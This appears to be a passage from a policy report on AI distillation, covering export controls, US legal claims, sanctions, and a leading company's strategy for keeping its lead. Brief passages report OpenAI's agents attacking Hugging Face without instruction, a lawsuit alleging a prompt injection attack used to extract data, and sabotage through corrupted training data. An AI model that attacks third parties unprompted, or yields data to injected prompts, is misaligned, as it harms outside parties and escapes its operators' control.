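A student model still has to be capable enough to learn from its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested this with small models and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them token by token. The students became much better at solving problems on the first try, but on every test their first-try score stayed below the share of problems they could solve before training when given many tries. Problems they had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement, so training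 mostly made occasional successes reliable. A student that imitates complete solutions might learn more that is new, because it sees methods it would never have tried. Even so, the result resembles the pattern in the Stasi's records, where stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to West Germany's.

A model's answers reveal much less about how its developer trained it. They don't show how the staff chose the data, kept thousands of chips working together, or noticed that a grader was rewarding the wrong thing. A rival can learn these things by hiring people who know them, reading what they publish, or making its own mistakes. It can also ask the model for help, whereas Soviet engineers could not ask a stolen Intel chip how to run their factory. Claude can write and correct training software, and US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software work.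 MiniMax has not said how much Claude Code helped.

### A more capable receiver

Economists call the ability to use and build on outside knowledge absorptive capacity. To see how much it matters, suppose a second country faces the same controls as the Soviet Union in the earlier illustration but can use 90 percent of what it receives rather than 40 percent.

| | Can use 40% of what it receives | Can use 90% of what it receives |
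|---|---|---|
| Controls let half through | 20% | 45% |
| No controls | 40% | 90% |

The more capable country gains more from half the technology than the less capable country gains from all of it. But the same controls reduce its gain by 45 percentage points, compared with 20 for the less capable country. So even though a more capable rival loses more from each restriction, it is harder to hold back to a given level.

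Lind and Mastanduno think China is much closer to the second column. Its companies built their solar industry partly with Australian expertise and Californian money, and they account for 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports. When export controls denied the Chinese chipmaker SMIC the most advanced machines for printing circuits, it used older ones to make chips one generation behind the best, though fewer of them worked. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Chinese AI company Z.ai probably gets far more out of its computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

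Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, because developers who are short of chips write more efficient software. DeepSeek's early models are some evidence for this. But Chinese companies still smuggle in restricted chips and rent others abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they were better off without them. Efficient software also becomes more valuable when a company has more chips to run it on.

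### Does copying keep the copier behind?

Miller argues that Soviet copies of chips were out of date by the time they reached production, and the same argument applies to distillation. Suppose a leading company releases a better model every four months, and a distiller needs three months to collect outputs, train a student and release it. Even a perfect copy would match the leader's newest model for only one month in every four. Copying more would not shorten the wait, because the distiller cannot start until the leader gives customers access to the new model.

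Distilled students also tend to inherit their teachers' limits. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distillation as imposing a ceiling on the student's performance, and cites a risk that the student will learn the teacher's particular flaws. But a student can surpass its teacher if its developer keeps training it, as Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed at Nvidia in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation, with a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher for programming, and then applied reinforcement learning to one subject after another.

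| Test | Student after imitation | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 63.1% | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.5% | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 68.3% | 69.6% | 81.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 76.0% | 77.0% | 85.0% |

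The student ended up slightly better than a model 48 times its size at competitive programming, where a program can check every solution. It remained well behind in science and general knowledge, where reinforcement learning added about one point each. A small model has less room to store facts, so a student as large as its teacher might do better on those tests. The teacher was also seven months old when Wang and colleagues published, and stronger models had appeared by then.

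A student model that has surpassed its teacher in some field no longer needs that teacher there. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) warns that a fixed teacher can start to steer such a student away from methods that work. The developer can then use the student as its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes how DeepSeek and others alternate reinforcement learning with distillation. They improve a model by reinforcement learning, collect its best reasoning traces, and train the original model on those traces to give it a better start on the next round.

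A developer that copies its rivals therefore stays behind only while it does little else. Soviet physicists, for example, copied an American atomic bomb and then largely worked out their own hydrogen bomb. A distiller that wants to move beyond copying in the same way needs training environments and a great deal of computing power, which are harder to get from a rival's answers.

### Hardware and text as things to control

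Export controls have always covered knowledge as well as hardware. Daniels and Krige (2022), in *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, argue that controlling the movement of information across borders has been central to American security policy since the 1940s. Epstein and colleagues explain that the controls cover knowledge that is neither secret nor freely available. In 1996, for example, a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the Californian company Loral, and Loral's engineers investigated the failure with the Chinese. American officials later accused the company of providing an illegal service that could improve China's missiles, and Loral settled for a $20 million fine.

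The outputs of an AI model fall into the same grey zone, since the provider sells them to the public but forbids some people to buy them. However, officials could identify Loral's engineers and ask what they had discussed, whereas a distiller's questions may look like anyone else's, and no single answer reveals much. According to the Bucy report, exporters should have worried more about direct teaching than about what a rival could learn by taking products apart. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a review of Daniels and Krige's book, says the report played down reverse engineering. But a rival can learn directly from a language model's answers, without taking the model apart.

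Customs officers cannot stop text from crossing a border. The 64 billion tokens in the earlier cost estimate would take up roughly 250 gigabytes and fit on a memory card, though a distiller would normally send them over the internet. The only good place to stop them is on the provider's servers, before the answers go out. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the US order of June 2026 treated access to Anthropic's newest models like a shipment, requiring a licence for any transfer to a foreign person, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

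Chips are much more like the goods on CoCom's lists. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments keep returning to computing power because they can control it with methods they already have, by setting a threshold, licensing shipments and inspecting data centres. For example, the American rule on overseas data centres that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence once a centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares chips to the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its test scores. Distillation weakens that link, as Nvidia's small student model shows, but it doesn't remove the need for chips.

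Chips can get past controls too. A few of them fit in a shoebox, and Lind and Mastanduno cite reports of $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China. But a modern training run needs thousands of chips in one place, along with power, cooling and repairs, so a large cluster is more like the supercomputers that Soviet spies never managed to supply. A company can also make do with weaker chips by using more of them. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who estimates that a Chinese developer might need 3,000 of the H800 chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controlling hardware made sense in the Cold War but argues that AI has outgrown it. That is a good argument against relying on chip controls alone but a weak one for dropping them, because a distiller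 still needs hardware for everything the teacher's outputs do not provide.

Controls on chips also need more cooperation from other countries than controls on models do. Three American companies sell most of the models that distillers want, and one government can regulate all three. The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States has to negotiate with each government separately because CoCom has no real successor. Chinese companies have stockpiled equipment in the months between the United States announcing controls and its partners deciding whether to join them.

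International control lists would be even slower. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* estimates that countries need at least two years to agree on an item. That delay was tolerable for machine tools, which stayed useful for decades. An AI company replaces its best model several times in two years, so a list of particular models would be out of date before it took effect.

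## What can law and sanctions add?

Law adds little against a distiller in China, because no American statute forbids distillation as such, and the claims a provider could bring are hard to prove and even harder to enforce. Sanctions require much less proof and could cut a company off from American chips. But by early December 2026, the US government had apparently not sanctioned anyone for distillation.

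### Claims a provider could bring

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", but it objects to competitors that copied Claude through false accounts and from countries it does not serve. To sue them, it would need one of a few established legal claims.

| Claim | What the provider must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | it owns a copyright in the answers, and the distiller had no right to copy them | no human wrote the answers |
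| Breach of contract | the distiller accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | the distiller may have used a false name or a reseller |
| Trade secret theft | the distiller used improper means to take valuable information that the provider protects | the provider sells the answers, and reverse engineering is legal |
| Computer fraud | the distiller entered a computer system without permission | the people responsible are in China |

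American copyright protects only what people create. Any human creativity in a question and its answer probably came from the distiller, who wrote the question. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on case summaries from its rival Westlaw. But people wrote those summaries, and the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

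Contract law looks more promising because OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but those terms bind only those who accept them. A developer that buys logs from a transfer station has not agreed to Anthropic's terms, and the reseller may be an anonymous individual. If Anthropic won a judgment against a company with no American assets, it would still have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would be easier to reach than a start-up.

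A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that a model's weights easily qualify, but it is unclear whether answers sold to the public do. The law also lets a competitor buy a product and work out how it functions. A provider could argue that distillation takes abilities the provider chose not to hand over, and that a customer who broke the terms was not doing ordinary reverse engineering.

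The most helpful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*, from 2020. The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. The appeals court held that anyone was free to look up each quote, but that using a bot to take more than any person could by hand might well be improper. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators was also far larger than a person could manage. But AI companies sell API access so that software can send requests in bulk, and automation alone would therefore not show that a customer had done anything wrong. The precedent is also little help against a distiller who wants only a thousand traces.

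A model's hidden reasoning is probably a better candidate for a trade secret than its answers, because the provider withholds it from customers and a distiller has to trick the model into revealing it. The medical AI company OpenEvidence made a somewhat similar claim when it sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used a "prompt injection attack" to extract data from its AI, and that this was both theft of trade secrets and breach of contract. More than a year later, the law firm Beck Reed Riden knew of no published decision directly about distillation.

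The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids entering a computer without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that someone allowed to see information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a genuine account who uses a model's outputs to train a rival has therefore probably not committed a computer crime. A company that returns under false names after a ban is at greater legal risk, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that a charge under the Act may fit better than one of trade secret theft. American prosecutors could not arrest engineers in China, though an indictment might keep them from travelling to countries that would extradite them.

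A provider that relies on trade secrets also has to show that the developer used what it took. A court dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI because xAI had not connected OpenAI to the alleged theft by former employees. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would next have had to show that a particular stolen file had shaped a finished model. A distiller could also say that it used Claude's answers only to check its own model, which produces much the same traffic as distillation. A watermark that survived training would help disprove that claim.

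### Is access to a model an export?

The government could avoid most of these difficulties if selling a foreigner access to a model counted as an export. It could then require a licence, and a provider that served a forbidden customer would itself break the law. The Commerce Department relied on this theory in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

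Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreigners everywhere.

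Under American rules, an export can be either sending a controlled item abroad or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". The dispute is over whether a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received the model's technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to think that access is not an export. A user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rule on deemed exports also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code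 from it.

Commerce would probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Distillation does weaken the comparison with object code, because reconstructing source code is slow, while a distiller can train a useful student model from purchased answers fairly quickly. But the student has its own weights, and its developer never receives the teacher's. Commerce's argument also applies only to customers who collect answers in bulk, whereas the June order covered a foreigner asking a single question.

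The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as instructions for making a restricted weapon part. The user receives the answer, so nobody would have to argue about whether the model had been released. The theory seems a poor fit for distillation, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. If a model isn't a controlled item, answers that help someone train one aren't controlled on that ground.

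Sanctions law is also an uncertain basis for restricting access. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president wide power over foreign transactions, and the Treasury has used it to restrict Russia's access to some cloud services. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from that power, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. Under the existing rules, the argument against treating access as an export is stronger, and Congress could settle the matter by changing the law.

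### What Washington had done by December 2026

In its memorandum of April 23, 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House promised to explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable but imposed no penalties. The State Department told American diplomats around the world to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Reuters report cited in Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). In July the White House publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, as Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

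The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on April 15. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would order an assessment of foreign distillation, create a public list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). But on November 15, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

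Supporters also tried to attach penalties for distillation to Congress's annual defence bill. A group of organisations asked for this in FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026). In July, however, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, listed three bills headed for the Senate's version, all about chips. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the bill.

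Two milder bills would help companies defend themselves. The first would let AI developers share more information about attacks, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The second bill would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on defending against distillation, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

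The government can already put foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires anyone selling them controlled American goods to get a licence. A panel of several agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October Commerce had listed nobody over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). On November 24 it listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six firms linked to the data-centre company Megaspeed, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

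### What a sanctioned company would lose

To list a company, Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. It does not have to show a court which answers were used to train which model. Just Security proposes starting with a listing and adding harsher measures if the copying continues.

| Step | What the developer loses | What remains available |
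|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American chips and other controlled goods, unless Commerce grants a licence | many rented chips abroad, and purchases through new subsidiaries |
| New sanctions order | training on American companies' clouds; the order could also freeze the US assets of the staff and resellers involved | clouds run by companies elsewhere |
| Full blocking | nearly all dealings with Americans; foreign clouds that serve it risk sanctions too | Chinese chips, and data it has already collected |

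Losing computing power would hurt Moonshot most, but adding the company to the Entity List would not by itself cut off the overseas chips it depends on. Chinese companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings, and the United States suspended a rule meant to cover such subsidiaries automatically until November 2026.

Sanctions deter a company only if it expects to avoid them by behaving differently. It has a reason to stop distilling when

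$$(p_{\text{distil}} - p_{\text{abstain}}) \times L > G.$$

Here *p* is the probability of sanctions in each case, *L* is what they would cost the company, and *G* is what distillation is worth to it. Suppose sanctions would cost $500 million and distillation is worth $100 million. If distilling raises the probability of sanctions from 5 to 30 percent, its expected cost is $125 million, and the company should stop. If the company's military ties already put the probability at 20 percent, distilling raises it by only 10 percentage points. The expected cost is then $50 million, and the company should carry on.

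Sanctions can fail to deter distillation. The US Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise, and US agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 afterwards. The listing may have slowed Z.ai, but it gave the company no reason to avoid distillation, since it was already on the list. Just Security recommends telling companies exactly what they must do to have penalties lifted, which would give listed companies a reason to avoid distillation.

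Open-weight releases weaken sanctions further, because others can keep running a published model whatever happens to its developer. A penalty on Moonshot could reduce its income and delay its next model, but could not take Kimi K3 out of circulation. The penalty might also hurt American firms. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

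China can also deter the United States. Its commerce ministry calls distillation normal practice and has threatened countermeasures. American AI laboratories sell little in China, so punishing them would achieve little. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more serious threat, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. The administration's delay over DeepSeek suggests that concern about Beijing's reaction already affects American decisions.

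### The charge of double standards

American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic complained about distillation five months later, Elon Musk asked how anyone dared to steal "the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders". Musk later admitted in court that his company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate your own.

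Fudan University adds that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the early models Alpaca and Vicuna using outputs from OpenAI's models. It also cites Cursor's use of Kimi, but that comparison is weak because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on.

Just Security replies that the Chinese developers used tens of thousands of false accounts, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has its own security interest regardless of what the companies did. These points justify treating a Chinese military supplier differently from xAI, but they don't show that training on another model's answers is theft. In the authors' case, the judge found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims over pirated copies proceed. By analogy, the strongest complaint against the distillers is about how they obtained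 Claude's answers. American laboratories may hesitate to argue more than that in court, because they defend their own training on other people's text as fair use.

A law that punishes the training itself could also cover ordinary research. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act but objects that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at will. Under a broad reading, the same law might cover the Shanghai researchers who openly trained a model on about 5,000 answers from o1, and a foreign academic who reached Claude through a reseller to test it, as well as an operation with 25,000 false accounts. A narrower law could require both deception and large-scale collection for a competing commercial model, but it would then miss small, careful campaigns.

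## What does this mean for a strategy of staying ahead?

American officials and AI companies want to stop distillation largely because they want the United States to stay ahead. Some value a lead for the power it would bring, while others want it to give developers time to make AI safe. Access controls can add some months to a lead, but they can't make it longer than the time a rival would need to catch up on its own. A strategy that needs a lead of a year or more therefore has to rely mainly on something else, such as control of chips.

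### A lead as power

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for a large lead. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armed forces by 2028, and wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by then. With that lead, an ability that appeared in American models in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, Anthropic argues, democracies could repair their computer systems, speed up research on chips and medicine, and set international rules for AI. It also thinks a government could start using a new military ability within weeks.

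Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a better model brings power so quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he draws on his study of more than ten earlier technologies with many uses. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. If wide adoption matters more than being first, a few months' lead brings little advantage, and controls that block honest customers could do more harm than good. The Chinese government also stresses adoption. Through its "AI Plus" programme, it aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the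 US and China*.

The history of electricity is a better guide to some uses of AI than to others. Factories had to replace their machinery to benefit from electric motors, and most companies and armies will also have to reorganise to get much out of AI. But a small team of hackers can use a new model the day they get it, and the company that built it can immediately use it to help develop the next one. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal in cyberattacks and AI research even if Ding is right about the wider economy. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that one country can have the best model while another has more robots, factories and trained engineers, so a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

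### A lead as time for safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. He also cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thinks "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators and that democracies coordinate their pace, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

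The size of the lead limits this plan. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the United States used its whole lead for safety work, it would gain at most a year, the low end of "a year or two".

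Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think developers need far longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States needs an agreement with China. The group also estimates how much time particular measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
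| 14 days before a developer may use each new model for AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks until AI automates AI research |
| 60 to 90 days before such use | about 2 months until AI automates AI research |

The first delay is short because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is on hold. All three figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that announcing a delay of weeks can gain a company only days.

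Staying ahead also conflicts with slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead commercially when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

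Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. This is plausible, but theory supports it less clearly than the company suggests. Ding cites an analysis by Armstrong and colleagues in which developers keep their progress secret from one another. In that analysis, adding competitors made the race more dangerous when developers' capability was low, but less dangerous when it was higher.

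### Sabotage and haste

A lead could also provoke the countries that fall behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A threatened power would first sabotage the project, perhaps by having an insider corrupt the training data or by hacking a data centre's cooling system, and might eventually fire missiles. Building a data centre underground would make it safer from missiles but could take three to five times as long as normal construction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter any bid for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation has deterred nuclear war.

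They also expect officials who fear defeat to rush, and perhaps to accept a risk of more than 10 percent that people would lose control of AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

It is uncertain how likely an attack would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over AI. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and few governments would attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Covert sabotage seems more likely than war, because it is cheaper and the attacker can deny it.

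A rival's beliefs about a lead may matter more than the size of the lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States promise not to use AI to threaten another country's survival. Such promises are hard to believe, because a country that became far more powerful would have less reason to keep them. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival who expects to catch up needs less reassurance. The possibility of copying may therefore make sabotage less tempting, and access controls that seemed to shut a rival out for good could make sabotage more tempting.

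A comparison with nuclear weapons shows why fear of disaster might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be before a country strikes first:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. If *π* is 0.5 and *I* is 10, doubling *D* from 100 to 200 raises the threshold for striking from 120 to 220, so greater potential damage makes waiting more attractive. In the paper's version of an AI race, *D* no longer affects the decision, because a developer that waits does not make a global catastrophe any less likely. This assumes the rival will go ahead anyway. If the rival needs the leader's models to make progress, the leader can reduce the danger by waiting.

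### An illustrative formula for the lead

A rival can match a new model in two ways. It can reach the same ability through its own work, or wait for the model's release and copy it. As an illustration, suppose that the rival's arrival depends only on the faster route:

$$\text{lead} = \min(i,\ r + c)$$

Here *i* is how many months the rival would trail if it worked alone, *r* is how many months the leader holds a finished model before releasing it, and *c* is how many months copying takes after release. If *i* is 8, *r* is 2 and *c* is 3, the rival catches up by copying after 5 months. If access controls raise *c* to 6, catching up takes 8 months with or without copying, so raising *c* further does not extend the lead.

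Better chip controls alone might not help either. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor in the AI gap with China. But if chip controls raise *i* from 8 to 14 months, while the delay before release stays at 2 months and copying still takes 3, the lead stays at 5 months. For the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants, both *i* and *r* + *c* have to be at least 12. With the same release delay, copying would have to take 10 months, and by then the leader would probably have replaced the model.

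If the leader in this example slows down and finishes its model *s* months later than it could have, a rival working alone is only *i* − *s* months behind, but a rival that copies still has to wait for the release.

| Leader slows down by | Lead if copying takes 3 months | Lead if copying takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
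| 8 months | none | none |

If copying takes 3 months, the leader can slow down by 3 months without losing any of its lead, because the rival was going to catch up by copying anyway. *America First*, an essay on slowing American AI without a treaty, similarly argues that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, slowing those models would slow Chinese ones too. The essay admits that this is speculation without much evidence. But if distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, American companies have more room to slow down than they usually admit. If Chinese developers could do nearly as well without it, stronger access controls will achieve little.

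The bottom row of the table matters most for Amodei's plan. It shows that the leader can slow down for 8 months before a rival overtakes it, with or without access controls. That limit depends on *i*, the rival's ability to work alone.

The formula leaves out several things. A real rival copies and does its own research at the same time, so it should arrive sooner than by either route alone. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids both *r* and *c*. A copied model may match its teacher in programming but not in science, and a distiller that loses one teacher can switch to another.

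The largest simplification is treating *i* as fixed. A developer that has relied on copied material for years may be slower on its own than its record suggests, and would fall further behind with each generation if providers cut it off. Access controls would then raise *i* as well, and their benefit would grow over time. The measured gap of roughly four to nine months can't be used to estimate *i*, because it reflects whichever route is faster.

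### What a leading company can do with its best model

The table below uses the same numbers to compare a company's options. Its last column shows how long the company can sell the model to the public before a rival matches it.

| Option | *r* | *c* | Lead | Time on sale without an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Stronger access controls | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 6 months |
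| Three extra months with selected partners only | 5 months | 3 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Internal use only | no release | no copying | 8 months | none |
| Faster public release | half a month | 3 months | 3.5 months | 3 months |

Stronger access controls look best here because they lengthen the lead without delaying sales. They cost a company fairly little revenue, though hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder for outsiders to check, and banning whole nationalities would anger allies. The 6 is doubtful because nobody has shown that the safeguards of 2026 doubled the time copying takes, and they may hardly slow a small, careful distiller.

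Releasing a model to selected partners first can produce the same lead. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The partners gained time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool, and a distiller had far fewer accounts to hide among. The company earns less until it releases the model more widely, although the partners may pay well. Waiting 8 months instead of 5 would not extend the lead in this example, and a rival's equal model would already be on the market.

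Much of the harm from such a programme falls on people outside it. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, one security researcher said that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate threats. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, after American models refused to help, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Allies may also resent waiting for access, as they had to in June 2026, when the American government at first restored Mythos 5 only to American companies and agencies. That resentment could threaten the American lead, because chip controls need the cooperation of countries such as the Netherlands and Japan.

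Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees would go further and keep the strongest models inside their companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and some want to stop training new ones. One idea is to sell narrower products for science, mathematics and business that use the best models without giving customers general access to them.

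Keeping the model for internal use would make copying very hard, though a distiller could still learn from the products' results. But in the formula, internal use doesn't extend the lead beyond what the right combination of access controls and partner release gives, because the rival can still catch up on its own after 8 months. The company would also lose the income from its best model and have to pay for the next one by selling older models, and after 8 months the best model on the market might be Chinese.

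Keeping a model internal also removes most outside scrutiny, because customers and independent researchers can't report faults in a model they have never used. The model can still be dangerous inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could replace some of the lost scrutiny, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But they would see one company's models on terms the company agreed to, unless a law required more.

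A company could instead release its models faster. Lambert, in Interconnects, sees an advantage for developers such as Z.ai that publish within days. If their models improve by learning from real use, releasing earlier gives them more data to learn from, and their products stay competitive for longer before a better model appears. Customers and allies also get new abilities sooner, and many more people can look for faults. But the company has less time to test its models, and copying starts earlier. In the example, the lead falls to 3.5 months and the period of unmatched sales stays at 3 months, so the company starts selling earlier but doesn't extend its advantage.

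### Does copying make frontier spending unprofitable?

If rivals can copy every new model cheaply, companies may stop paying to develop them. Suppose being the only seller of the best model earns a company an extra $1 billion a month. By the formula, if copying took 6 months instead of 3, the company would earn roughly $3 billion more per model. A company that expected no advantage would have to recover its costs in a market where copies kept prices low.

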